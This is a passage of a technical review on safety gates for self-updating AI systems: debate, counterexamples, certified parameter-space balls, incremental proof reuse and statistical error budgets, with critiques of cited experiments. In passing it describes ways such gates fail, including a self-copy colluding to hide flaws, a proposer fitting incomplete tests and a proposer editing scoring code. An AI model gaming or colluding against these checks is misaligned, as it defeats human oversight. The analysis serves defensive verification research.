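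Repeated attempts can undo this protection. Lu calculates that if a wrong answer passes with probability 1/4 and the proposer may submit it three times, it has a 37/64 chance, or about 58%, of passing at least once. The operator can reduce the error by requiring more tests for each submission, and twenty tests bring it down to about one in a million.

### Debate

A weak verifier can also be helped by having two strong systems argue in front of it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. One debater defends an answer, the other looks for flaws, and a human judge decides who is right. Their paper shows that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. As in Shamir's result, the heavy computation is left to the systems being checked,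 and an honest debater might need exponential time to play perfectly.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of the honest debater as well as the judge. Suppose, for example, that one debater runs a test program for a million steps and reports that the agent passed, but the other runs the same program and gets a different result. They compare the program's state at the halfway point. If they agree there, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They repeat this within the disputed half, and after about 20 comparisons they have found a single step on which they disagree. The judge checks only that step. An honest debater only has to run the program and keep a record, even if the opponent has far more computing power. The full protocols also cover calculations that rely on human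 judgement at some steps.

Doubly-efficient debate handles a narrower set of questions in exchange. The honest debater must be able to carry out the calculation, so the method is for work that is feasible but too long for the judge to go through. It doesn't make PSPACE-hard questions quick to settle.

An argument in words is harder to divide up than a calculation. A dishonest debater could split the claim that a patch is safe into 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false, when neither side knows which. An opponent who has time to check ten at random finds the false one only 1% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The first debater can then challenge an estimate,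 and the debate continues on that part. Their paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the conclusion doesn't change drastically when the estimates are slightly wrong. A safety argument that needs all 1,000 steps to hold may not meet that condition.

Debate also needs an opponent that can find the flaw and will report it. In a self-updating system, the easiest opponent to use is another copy of the version that wrote the patch. That copy is likely to overlook the same mistakes, and if the system is trying to get an unsafe patch approved, the copy may hide any it does find. A frozen earlier version or a model from a different developer would be safer, though it may be less capable.

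### Returning counterexamples

A proof that an update is bad can be very short, because one input on which the update fails is enough. A verifier that returns this counterexample keeps the proposer from repeating the mistake. In an experiment with small logical programs and no language model, Lu measured how much checking this can avoid.

Each of the larger programs takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs through seven gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, which allows 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 different programs. The verifier has a table of the right output for all 256 combinations of inputs. The proposer has no access to this table and has to find the program that matches it. If a candidate is wrong, the verifier returns the first combination on which it fails, with the correct output.

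Lu compared two proposers that go through the candidates in the same order. The first submits each candidate in turn. The second keeps the counterexamples and skips any candidate that gets one of them wrong. Over all 2,187 targets and 16 orders, the first needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, while the second averaged 10.42 and never needed more than 35.

The 1,094 follows from the length of the list, because going through 2,187 candidates one by one takes (2,187 + 1)/2 attempts on average. The 10.42 implies that each counterexample eliminated roughly half of the remaining candidates, since halving 2,187 eleven times leaves about one.

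The count of verifier calls leaves out the proposer's work. The proposer that uses counterexamples still goes through the same 1,094 candidates on average and tests each one against the counterexamples it has kept. Lu warns against assuming that computing time falls by as much as the number of calls. The saving is large when verification is the slow part. If each check took four hours, 1,094 checks would take about six months and 10.42 would take less than two days. For a coding agent, though, writing candidates may be the slow part. The experiment started with a complete list of candidates, whereas a language model has to write each patch before testing it.

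Counterexamples made the search faster without making the verifier less strict. Lu proves that the proposer never skips a correct candidate and always ends up with the same program it would have found without counterexamples. Counterexamples also can't get the proposer around a restriction on what it may edit. When it could change only the four gates next to the inputs, it could reach only 81 programs, however much feedback it received.

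These guarantees depend on a verifier that checks every input. Lu also describes a faulty program that looks up items in a list of three. One repair handles positions past the end of the list but not negative ones. It passes a verifier that tests only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, and fails one that also tests −1. If an operator returns counterexamples from an incomplete set of tests, the proposer can learn to submit programs that pass those tests but still contain a fault that none of them covers.

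## Certificates that also cover nearby versions

A proof or test result normally covers one version, so a self-updating system needs a new proof or test after every update. But if the update is small, most of the old evidence may still apply. The operator can certify all versions close to the current one at once, so that later updates only need a quick check that they are close enough. Alternatively, the verifier can start each new proof from the previous one.

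### A safe distance

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) takes the first approach instead of training a classifier to guess whether an update is safe. The main example is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around three round obstacles. The network has 240 parameters, so each version is a point in a 240-dimensional space, and the distance between two versions is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their points. A version is unsafe if it steers the robot's centre into an obstacle.

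The verifier needs two numbers. The safety margin *m* is the closest that the certified version brings the robot to any obstacle on a fixed set of routes. The Lipschitz constant *L* limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of distance between versions. A version at distance *x* from the certified one shifts the path by at most *Lx*, and if *Lx* is less than *m*, the robot still misses every obstacle. All versions closer than *r* = *m*/*L* are therefore safe. They form a ball around the certified version, and the verifier accepts any update that lands inside it.

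A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports the experiments. For the robot, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so *r* was 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. Changing every parameter by 0.0005 would exceed this radius. Measuring the distance took about 0.01 milliseconds, while a full test, which simulates the robot, took 410 milliseconds. Scrivens tested 200 random versions inside the ball, and all were safe. The verifier then accepted all 500 proposed updates with no false approvals.

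Each of those 500 updates must have started from the certified version. They were random changes with a typical length of 0.0051, so if each had built on the last, they would have left the ball by about the third update. The result supports the claim that the ball is safe, but it doesn't show a system improving 500 times in a row. In another experiment, with a ball about five times as large, Scrivens moved the network steadily in the direction that improved its performance. Performance rose by about 3% before the network came close to the ball's edge.

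The verifier also rejects many safe updates. When Scrivens made the random changes about 30 times larger, which is the size used for testing the classifiers, the changes typically landed 21 radii from the centre. About 19% of changes that large are safe, but the verifier accepted none of them. Restricting what an update may change can help. The safe distance is 37 times larger if the update changes only the network's time constants, which set how quickly its units respond.

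### What the guarantee depends on

The margin covers only the 100 routes that Scrivens tested, each with a fixed start and target position. A version inside the ball could still hit an obstacle on another route. Scrivens acknowledges this and points out that safety standards for aircraft and cars also certify systems for a defined set of conditions. Covering all routes would take far more tests. The robot moves in a square 20 units wide, so a grid of start and target positions 0.1 units apart would contain about 1.6 billion pairs.

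The value of *L* is also uncertain, because Scrivens estimated it from samples. He altered the certified network in 300 ways, took the greatest sensitivity he found and multiplied it by 2.5. Sampling can show that *L* is at least a certain size, but it can't rule out a more sensitive direction that none of the samples followed. The factor of 2.5 is a precaution against this, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is high enough.

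For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculates *L* analytically and calls the resulting guarantee unconditional. For a 240-parameter network, *L* is 141, which gives a radius of 0.0021, less than a third of the sampled one. At 17,408 parameters, the radius is 0.00003. Even these small balls may not be fully proved, because the calculation follows how sensitive the robot's path is at the certified version, but the guarantee requires a limit that holds at every version in the ball. A much more cautious bound in the same paper puts *L* at 3,227, which would reduce the 240-parameter network's radius to about 0.0001.

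Estimating *L* takes time too. If each of the 300 samples takes as long as a full test, the estimate takes about two minutes. The distance check then saves time only if the operator uses the same ball for more than 300 updates.

### Moving the ball

A system that keeps improving will eventually leave the ball. Scrivens deals with this by chaining balls together:

1. Run the full test on the current version to measure its margin.
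2. Estimate *L* around this version and calculate the radius.
3. Propose a fixed number of updates that should improve performance, and accept those that land inside the ball.
4. Choose the accepted version with the best performance, run the full test on it, and make it the centre of the next ball.

Over five runs, each with ten balls and 50 proposals per ball, the robot's performance improved by an average of 10.4%, with no false approvals. The distance from the starting version to the final one was about 3.5 times the first ball's radius.

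Running the full safety test only once per ball saves less work than it seems to, because Step 4 needs a performance score for every accepted version, so each one has to be run anyway. A simulation that measures how well the robot reaches its target can also record whether it hits anything. Testing safety at the same time would therefore add little work, unless the performance score uses far fewer routes than the safety test. If each new ball needs 300 samples to estimate *L*, that takes six times as many simulations as the 50 safety tests the ball replaces. Chaining makes more sense when the safety test takes much more work than the performance test, for example because people have to review the results.

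Scrivens also tried chaining on Reacher, a standard simulation of a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. The network had 496 parameters, and each of the ten balls had 40 proposals. Average reward rose by 4.31 points. In the run he reports in detail, the margin nearly doubled and the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.780, with every later ball larger than the first. He concludes that improvement made the system safer, but the experiment defines "unsafe" as an average reward below −20, so any increase in reward also increases the distance from the limit. The result provides little evidence about cases where safety and performance differ.

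### Why shrinking margins bring the cost back

When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank instead. The table shows four of the ten balls from one run.

| Ball | Average reward | Margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.8 | 0.046 | 0.084 |
| 4 | −10.0 | 0.029 | 0.192 |
| 7 | −9.8 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 10 | −9.8 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The margin probably shrinks because the quickest route to a target often passes close to an obstacle, so optimising for speed moves the arm towards the obstacle. The radius is the margin divided by *L*, so it eventually shrinks too. It grew for a while in this run because the estimate of *L* fell faster than the margin.

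Suppose each update moves the network 0.004 in the same direction. The first ball then covers about 21 updates before the next full test, but the last covers only one. By then the operator runs a full test after almost every update, much as they would without a ball, and also has to estimate *L* each time.

This gets worse with each ball. Suppose *L* is 2.5 times the true sensitivity, and the system moves straight towards an obstacle until it reaches the edge of the ball. It has then used 40% of its margin, so the next ball is 60% as large. After ten balls, 0.6% of the original margin is left. The system never quite reaches the obstacle, but each full test covers less distance than the last. In the run in the table, the margin fell by about 35% per ball on average. The last three balls took the network only 0.008 further from its starting point, with no visible gain in reward.

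An operator could set a minimum margin and refuse any new centre whose margin is smaller. This would keep the balls at a useful size if *L* stayed about the same, but the system would have to give up any improvements that lie closer to the obstacle.

The obstacles also exposed an error in the guarantee. In one of five runs, the verifier approved six unsafe versions in 400 checks, which would have been impossible if *m* and *L* had both been right. *L* was most likely too low, despite the factor of 2.5. Scrivens gives the false approval rate across all five runs as 0.35%. If errors at that rate were independent, the verifier would have about a one in four chance of approving at least one unsafe version in 80 updates.

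### Fine-tuning a language model

Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. He fine-tuned it for 200 steps with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights (about 1.26 million here). The full safety test consisted of ten adversarial prompts. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed only the distance check. The other 42 needed the full test, and all passed.

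Scrivens estimates that the 42 tests took about 21 minutes and that 200 would have taken about 100. These can't be measured times, because he reports that the whole experiment took 754 seconds, less than 13 minutes. A second run with 50 prompts per test had 49 full tests and took 3,787 seconds. If everything other than the tests took equally long in both runs, each prompt took about 1.5 seconds. On that assumption, the 42 tests took about 10 minutes, and 200 would have taken about 50. The share of tests avoided is still 79%, but the time saved is about half of what Scrivens claims.

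It is less clear that skipping those tests was safe. Scrivens calculates the radius as 1.0/90.59, or 0.0110, where the 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts that the model passed. The calculation should instead use the margin between that score and the safety limit. In the second run, a score of 0.98 counted as unsafe, so a model that passes all 50 prompts is one failure away from the limit. Using 0.02 as the margin would make the radius 50 times smaller. That radius would still be invalid if *L* measures changes in the pass rate, because the pass rate jumps whenever a prompt goes from pass to fail, and no finite *L* can limit a jump. If *L* instead measures changes in the network's outputs, the calculation wrongly divides a pass rate by a limit on output changes.

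The estimate of *L* that Scrivens used, 90.59, is also much lower than the formal limit he derives for a model of this size, which is 94 per layer, or about 2,630 for all 28 layers. With the same margin, the formal limit would make the radius 29 times smaller. The original ball covered fewer than five training steps on average, so nearly every step would then need a full test. The formal limit also seems to leave out how much later layers can amplify a change, which the derivation says must be included. Including it would make the radius smaller still.

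The run with 50 prompts gave much worse results. The distance check accepted 151 steps, about as many as before, but 20 of the 49 full tests failed, and the final model was also unsafe. A gate that worked as intended would have ended the run on a version that passed its own safety test, so either the run continued from versions that had failed, or the distance check approved an unsafe one. Scrivens presents the similar acceptance rates as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. But a distance check doesn't use the prompts, so its acceptance rate would be similar even if the ball contained many unsafe models.

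An experiment with GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, has a related problem. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the fine-tuned model's. Scrivens measured a margin of 16.31 and estimated *L* at 0.168, which gives a radius of 97. He capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the whole set of added weights, and all 50 versions tested inside that smaller ball were safe. Outside it, 8 of 100 versions were unsafe, at distances of about 3.8 or more. If any of those eight were closer than 97, the estimate of *L* was too low and only the arbitrary cap kept unsafe versions out of the ball.

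Scrivens describes the guarantee for language models as conditional on the estimate of *L* and says that the Qwen experiment doesn't validate the safety test. The experiments don't validate the radius either. They show that an operator can skip most full tests during fine-tuning, but not that the skipped tests would have passed.

### Starting from the previous proof

The second approach still checks every version, but reuses what the verifier learned from the last one. It suits branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks, such as α,β-CROWN. When rough limits don't settle a problem, these verifiers split it into cases by whether a unit is on or off. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the verifier has settled every leaf (a case it didn't split further).

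Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that the trees for a network and a slightly altered copy are often similar or even identical. Their tool, IVAN, uses the old tree to check the new network. They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and four units. Checking the original takes nine calculations, one for each case in the tree, and only five of those cases are leaves. The other four calculations fail to settle anything and lead to splits. IVAN saves time on the altered network in two ways:

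- **Reuse.** It starts directly from the five leaves, so it skips the four calculations that would probably fail again.
- **Pruning.** It removes splits that barely improved the limits in the old proof. This leaves three leaves, so the new proof takes three calculations instead of nine.

If a leaf no longer settles its case, IVAN splits it further. It also first tries the splits that worked well before.

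The new proof is as reliable as one made from scratch. Its leaves cover every case whatever the weights are, because each unit must be either on or off, and IVAN recalculates the limits for every leaf with the new weights. It reuses only the old proof's choice of splits, so a poor choice slows verification but can't cause a false approval. The ball verifier, by contrast, can approve an unsafe version if the value of *L* is wrong.

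Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mostly on networks whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the ordinary method for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest speed-up was 43 times, on a check that took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5 because pruning cut the tree from 345 cases to 28.

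The hardest checks sped up the most, with an average speed-up of 3.1 times on those that took more than 10 seconds with the ordinary method. Easy checks sped up little or became slightly slower, but this hardly mattered because they were so short. In one set, 83 checks with little or no speed-up took only 16 seconds altogether. Speeding up the hardest checks is useful in a queue, where a few long checks can cause most of the waiting.

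The 2.4-fold speed-up doesn't remove the exponential worst case, though. Each additional unit that the verifier has to split on can double the work, so the speed-up offsets little more than one such unit. The largest network that Ugare and colleagues tested had 9,508 units.

Ugare and colleagues also prove a result that resembles Scrivens's ball. Suppose an update changes only the last layer of a network. The old tree is certain to be enough if the change is no larger than the old proof's margin (the amount by which it cleared its limit) divided by a number that reflects how strongly the last layer's inputs can affect the result. For example, if the margin is 2 and that number is 50, any change of size up to 0.04 is covered. Ugare and colleagues use this to show when the verifier needs no new splits. It also means that every network within that distance has the property, so the operator could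 approve any of them after measuring the distance alone. Here the limit on sensitivity comes from the proof rather than from samples, but it applies only to changes in the last layer.

### Sharing other parts of a proof

Verifiers can also reuse results from the middle of a network. The verifier works through the layers in order and calculates the range of values each unit can take. Suppose it has proved that certain ranges at layer 2 always lead to a safe output. If a later check produces layer 2 ranges that fit inside those, the verifier can stop there. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced these stored ranges, called templates, for repeated checks of a single network, and up to 95% of checks matched a template.

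In 2022, Shubham Ugare, Gagandeep Singh and Sasa Misailovic extended the idea from one network to another with a tool called FANC, and reported speed-ups of up to 4.1 times. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that FANC makes templates for the original network and adapts them to similar ones. Unlike IVAN, FANC works with incomplete verifiers, and only for certain changes to the input, such as altering a small patch of an image.

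Templates don't always save time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for when they do. In simplified form, the speed-up is

*S* = 1 / (1 + *o* − *ρq*)

Here *o* is the time spent making and comparing templates, as a share of the ordinary checking time, *ρ* is the share of checks that match a template, and *q* is the share of layers the verifier can skip after a match. With seven layers and templates at layer 2, *q* is 5/7. If the overhead is 10% and 90% of checks match, checking is about 2.2 times as fast as with no templates. If only 10% match, it is about 3% slower.

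Whether checks match depends largely on how many units are stable, meaning the verifier can prove they are always on or always off. A template that covers many checks has to allow for every unit that is unstable in any of them. If different checks have different unstable units, the template becomes so broad that the verifier can't prove it safe. Das and colleagues found that this varies widely with how developers trained the network. Their tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of checks and skips the templates if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. These savings come from running many checks on one network. After an update, the operator would have to adapt the templates or make new ones, which adds to the overhead.

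Other recent work also reuses results within a single network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the leaves of one proof and reuses them for the next question about the same network, as IVAN does between networks. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of on and off units that the verifier has already ruled out, which made checking up to 1.9 times as fast.

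They prove this is sound when the new question is a narrower version of the old one and the network stays the same. It would not be sound after an update. Suppose the verifier has shown that no harmful output is possible with unit 3 on and unit 7 off. With new weights, that combination might allow a harmful output, so a verifier that skipped it could approve an unsafe network. A self-updating system can safely pass on advice about where to split, but the verifier has to recheck any conclusion that depends on the weights.

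*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, the most direct successor to IVAN among the recent tools. Olive uses the old proof to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample, and checks those first. It is clearly faster than IVAN when there is a counterexample and about as fast when there isn't. An operator can therefore reject bad updates sooner, while good ones take about as long to approve as with IVAN. This could help a great deal if most proposals are bad, since every quick rejection frees the verifier for the next one.

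### When updates are too large

Reusing a proof saves less time as the networks become less alike. The table shows the average speed-ups that Ugare and colleagues measured for five image classifiers. A value below 1 means that IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch. The last three columns show results for random changes to every weight.

| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
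|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and the speed-up was smaller for every network. With random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new network and the verifier wasted time on them. Ugare and colleagues point out that even the 2% changes alter a network more than rounding or ordinary fine-tuning usually does. An operator with spare machines could run both methods at once and take whichever verdict comes first, since both are sound.

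The ball verifier has a stricter version of the same limit, because a large update goes straight to a full test. An operator could make the proposer take smaller steps, but it would then need more steps to make the same progress. If those steps lead towards a safety boundary, the balls shrink and the savings disappear. Proof reuse can start from the latest network each time, so a long series of small updates doesn't make it less effective, provided that the proofs don't become harder.

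Neither method works directly for updates to an agent's scaffold. IVAN's tree refers to particular units, so the old and new networks must have the same structure. The ball needs a measure of distance that limits how much behaviour can change, and the number of altered lines doesn't limit that. Ugare and colleagues note that most changes to an ordinary program affect only a small part of it, so a verifier can often keep its results for the rest. This saves little if many other parts rely on the code that changed, as in the seL4 kernel.

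## Statistical evidence and the rising price of each update

Safe distances and reused proofs don't work for most changes to an agent's prompts or code. But an operator can always run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results, without knowing how the update works. Any comparison can be wrong by chance, and over many updates some probably will be. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and sets a limit in advance on the chance of error across the whole sequence of updates.

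### An error budget for the whole sequence

Wu and colleagues' procedure treats each candidate as follows:

1. The proposer generates candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The operator picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the rule for choosing test examples.
3. The operator opens test number *k* and sets aside an error allowance α<sub>k</sub> before seeing any results. A failed or interrupted test also uses up its allowance.
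4. Both versions run on the same fresh examples, and the candidate replaces the current version only if it passes the test.
5. The next proposal starts from whichever version is now in place.

The allowance α<sub>k</sub> is the highest permitted probability that test *k* approves a candidate that is no improvement. The allowances must sum to no more than a fixed total δ. One suitable choice is α<sub>k</sub> = δ/(*k*(*k*+1)), which for δ = 5% gives the first test 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Since 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k*+1), the first *K* allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(*K*+1)), which is always less than δ.

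The guarantee follows in two steps. Let F<sub>k</sub> be the event that test *k* approves a candidate that is no improvement. Whatever happened before the test, the probability of F<sub>k</sub> is at most α<sub>k</sub>. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

P(F<sub>1</sub> or F<sub>2</sub> or …) ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ δ

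With a 5% error budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every deployed version has a better true score than the one it replaced. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, so the guarantee holds even if the proposer learns from earlier verdicts.

The examples have to be fresh because a proposer can fit its candidates to tasks it has already seen. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that updates selected for their measured scores can overfit or make the system lose abilities that the test doesn't cover. The proposer must also be unable to edit the scoring code, the test data or the record of allowances.

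### The price of one update

Suppose each version scores between 0 and 1 on each example, so the difference between the two scores lies between −1 and 1. The true average difference, μ, is the candidate's gain. In the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, the candidate passes if its average lead over *n* examples exceeds √(2 ln(1/α<sub>k</sub>)/*n*). Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that such an average strays far from its true value, ensures that a candidate with no gain passes with probability at most α<sub>k</sub>.

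The same inequality shows how many examples a real improvement needs. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured lead is no more than √(2 ln(1/β)/*n*) below μ. The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if μ is larger than the two margins added together, which means

*n* > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α<sub>k</sub>) + √ln(1/β))²

The table applies this formula with a total budget of 5% and β = 0.1, so that a real improvement passes at least 90% of the time. The figures are not from the paper.

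| Test number | Examples for a gain of 0.02 | Examples for a gain of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,100 | 5.9 million |
| 10 | 92,100 | 9.2 million |
| 100 | 125,600 | 12.6 million |
| 1,000 | 157,800 | 15.8 million |

The thousandth test takes less than three times as long as the first, because test time grows only logarithmically with the test number. But detecting a gain one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long. Suppose a coding agent takes ten minutes per task and the operator has 100 machines. For a gain of 0.02, the first test takes about 8 days and the hundredth about 17. For a gain of 0.002, the hundredth takes nearly five years.

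Gains also have to shrink eventually. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, and even if a system kept improving forever, its total gains could not exceed 1. An operator who requires every version to beat the last will therefore need more and more evidence to verify each update, even if the proposer gets no worse.

The formula gives enough examples for this test, but other tests can need far fewer when the two versions usually get the same result. Suppose a candidate succeeds where the old version fails on 3% of tasks, and fails where the old version succeeds on 1%. The gain is 0.02, and a test that uses only the tasks where their results differ needs about 1,000 examples in the first round and 3,000 in the hundredth. If those two shares fall to 0.3% and 0.1%, the gain is 0.002 and the first test needs about 10,000 examples, which is a tenfold increase instead of the hundredfold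 increase the formula gives.

Another saving comes from stopping early. With the simple test, an operator who keeps checking the result and stops once it looks good will make too many errors. Wu and colleagues also use a test that works like a series of bets and allows repeated checks. The operator starts with one unit of play money and stakes a fraction of it, such as a fifth, on the candidate each time. With a stake of a fifth, a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α<sub>k</sub> is at most α<sub>k</sub>. The operator can therefore approve the candidate as soon as the money reaches that amount. With an allowance of 5%, a candidate that wins every time passes after 17 examples.

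### What the tests cost in practice

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a small numerical problem, in which each update changes how finely a program divides up a curve to calculate the area under it. The score is the share of 36 curves on which the program is accurate enough. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals for each of four rules, with these results at the looser of two accuracy requirements:

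| Rule | Sequences with a false approval | Final score | Comparisons per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within a 5% total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The error budget prevented false approvals, but it used nearly nine times as many comparisons as screening and raised the final score by less than two points. A separate 5% test for each candidate worked just as well and used slightly fewer comparisons. At the stricter accuracy requirement, screening also made no errors and reached the same score as the full method with a third of the comparisons.

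A second experiment used simulated proposals with known gains and losses. The budget reduced the share of sequences with a false approval from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference. Even with a separate 5% test for each proposal, at most one sequence in 2,000 included a harmful update.

The budget also blocked useful updates. When the largest available gain was 0.10, sequences with a total budget ended with about a quarter of the improvement that separate tests achieved. Each test could use at most 512 observations, and at the tenth test a gain of 0.10 had less than a 5% chance of passing. Wu and colleagues calculate that with 512 observations and the tenth test's allowance, even the best possible test would have approved that gain only 15% of the time.

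In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier for 90 passes through ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current version for 20 more passes, giving each copy a different learning rate (the size of each training step). They tested the most promising copy against its parent on 25,000 randomly drawn images.

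The first candidate was right where its parent was wrong on 3,941 draws, and wrong where its parent was right on 954. It passed easily and became the new version. The second scored 0.43 points better on development data, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the current version stayed in place. Each test took about 31 seconds, while training took just over four hours in total.

The certificate covers accuracy only on the pool of 49,968 images the researchers drew from. Running both models once on every image in the pool would have taken about a minute and given the exact difference. Statistical tests are more useful when the operator wants to know about new cases. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the rejected candidate was ahead by five images. If that lead were real, confirming it with the same kind of test would take about 3 million new images, or a little over an hour at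 the speed of this run.

In their revised paper, Wu and colleagues also stop counting some earlier results as certified. In one, 25 pairs of training runs on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, showed an average gain of 2.35 points. But 25 pairs were far too few for the test they had used, and the lower bound on the true gain was about −80.

### When a better score means a safer version

An error budget certifies improvement only on the score the operator chooses. Shao and colleagues measured a decline in a coding agent's refusals, and every step of that decline could have passed a test of coding ability. The same method could have blocked the decline if the score had been the share of harmful requests refused.

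A rare disaster may also barely affect an average, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit the worst losses. If an agent deletes a customer's database in one task out of 100,000, its average score changes by at most 0.00001. A direct test would count deletions instead. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 runs with no deletions. With the allowance for the hundredth test, the number rises to about 1.2 million.

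Safety may not require every version to be better than the last. Allowing each to be slightly worse makes approval easier, but small losses can accumulate, as Jean Feng and colleagues showed for medical algorithms in 2021. If each update may lose 0.1 points, 80 updates may lose 8. Comparing every version with a fixed safety level avoids this. The difference the test has to detect then shrinks only if new versions come closer to that level, not just because the system is improving.

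### Scrivens's argument against classifier gates

Scrivens argues that a gate which makes occasional mistakes can't keep a self-improving system both safe and improving. The gate is a classifier that uses some features of a proposed version to predict whether it is safe. At step *n*, it approves unsafe versions at a rate δ<sub>n</sub> and safe ones at a rate TPR<sub>n</sub>. For an endless sequence of updates, Scrivens requires the false approval rates to have a finite sum, which limits the total risk, and the true approval rates to have an infinite sum, so that the gate never effectively stops approving updates.

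His main theorem shows that the two conditions conflict if safe and unsafe versions overlap in the features the gate looks at, and if δ<sub>n</sub> is at most *c*/*n*<sup>p</sup> for some *p* above 1:

1. A gate can reduce false approvals only by also approving fewer safe versions that look similar. Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality to show that TPR<sub>n</sub> ≤ *C*·δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>, where *C* and β are constants and β is below 1.
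2. With the assumed limit on δ<sub>n</sub>, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*<sup>pβ</sup>.
3. If the overlap is large enough, β can be chosen so that *pβ* is above 1. The true approval rates then have a finite sum.

For example, suppose the gate gives each version a single score that follows a bell curve, and safe versions average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. If the gate uses the allowances δ/(*k*(*k*+1)), which total 5%, it approves 17% of safe versions at the first step, 1% at the tenth and 0.03% at the hundredth. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would approve fewer than one on average over the endless sequence.

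The theorem doesn't cover false approval rates that fall more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), and Scrivens accepts that a gate with such a rate might meet both conditions. He therefore adds a limit for finite sequences. With the same bell curves and no more than one expected false approval in a million steps, the gate can approve at most about 87 safe versions on average. He contrasts this with 500,000 for his ball verifier, but that figure assumes the verifier approves half of all proposals.

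Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on the small network that steers a robot around obstacles. One, trained before the sequence began, had false approval rates that added up to 184 over 500 steps. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. In a group of fifteen, the totals ranged from 49 to 89 for false approvals and from 64 to 112 for true ones. One of these fifteen had classified all its training examples correctly, but its totals were still 52 for false approvals and 66 for true ones.

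These classifiers were clearly poor gates, but the tests don't confirm the theorem, because no finite test can show that a sum is infinite. Scrivens uses further tests with artificial data to explain that the classifiers failed because their false approval rates stayed constant, as they will with any gate that never becomes stricter.

The theorem also doesn't apply to at least ten of the 18 classifiers, because it assumes that safe and unsafe versions overlap. In this setup, a network's parameters fully determine whether it is safe, so the versions can overlap only if the gate receives a summary of the parameters. Those ten classifiers received all 240 parameters, so their mistakes must have come from what they had learned.

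### Letting the evidence grow

Scrivens's theorem assumes that the gate gets about the same amount of evidence for every update. The features of safe and unsafe versions can change over time, but the difference between them must stay within a fixed limit. An operator who runs more tests as the sequence goes on breaks this assumption, because averaging over more tests makes safe and unsafe versions easier to tell apart.

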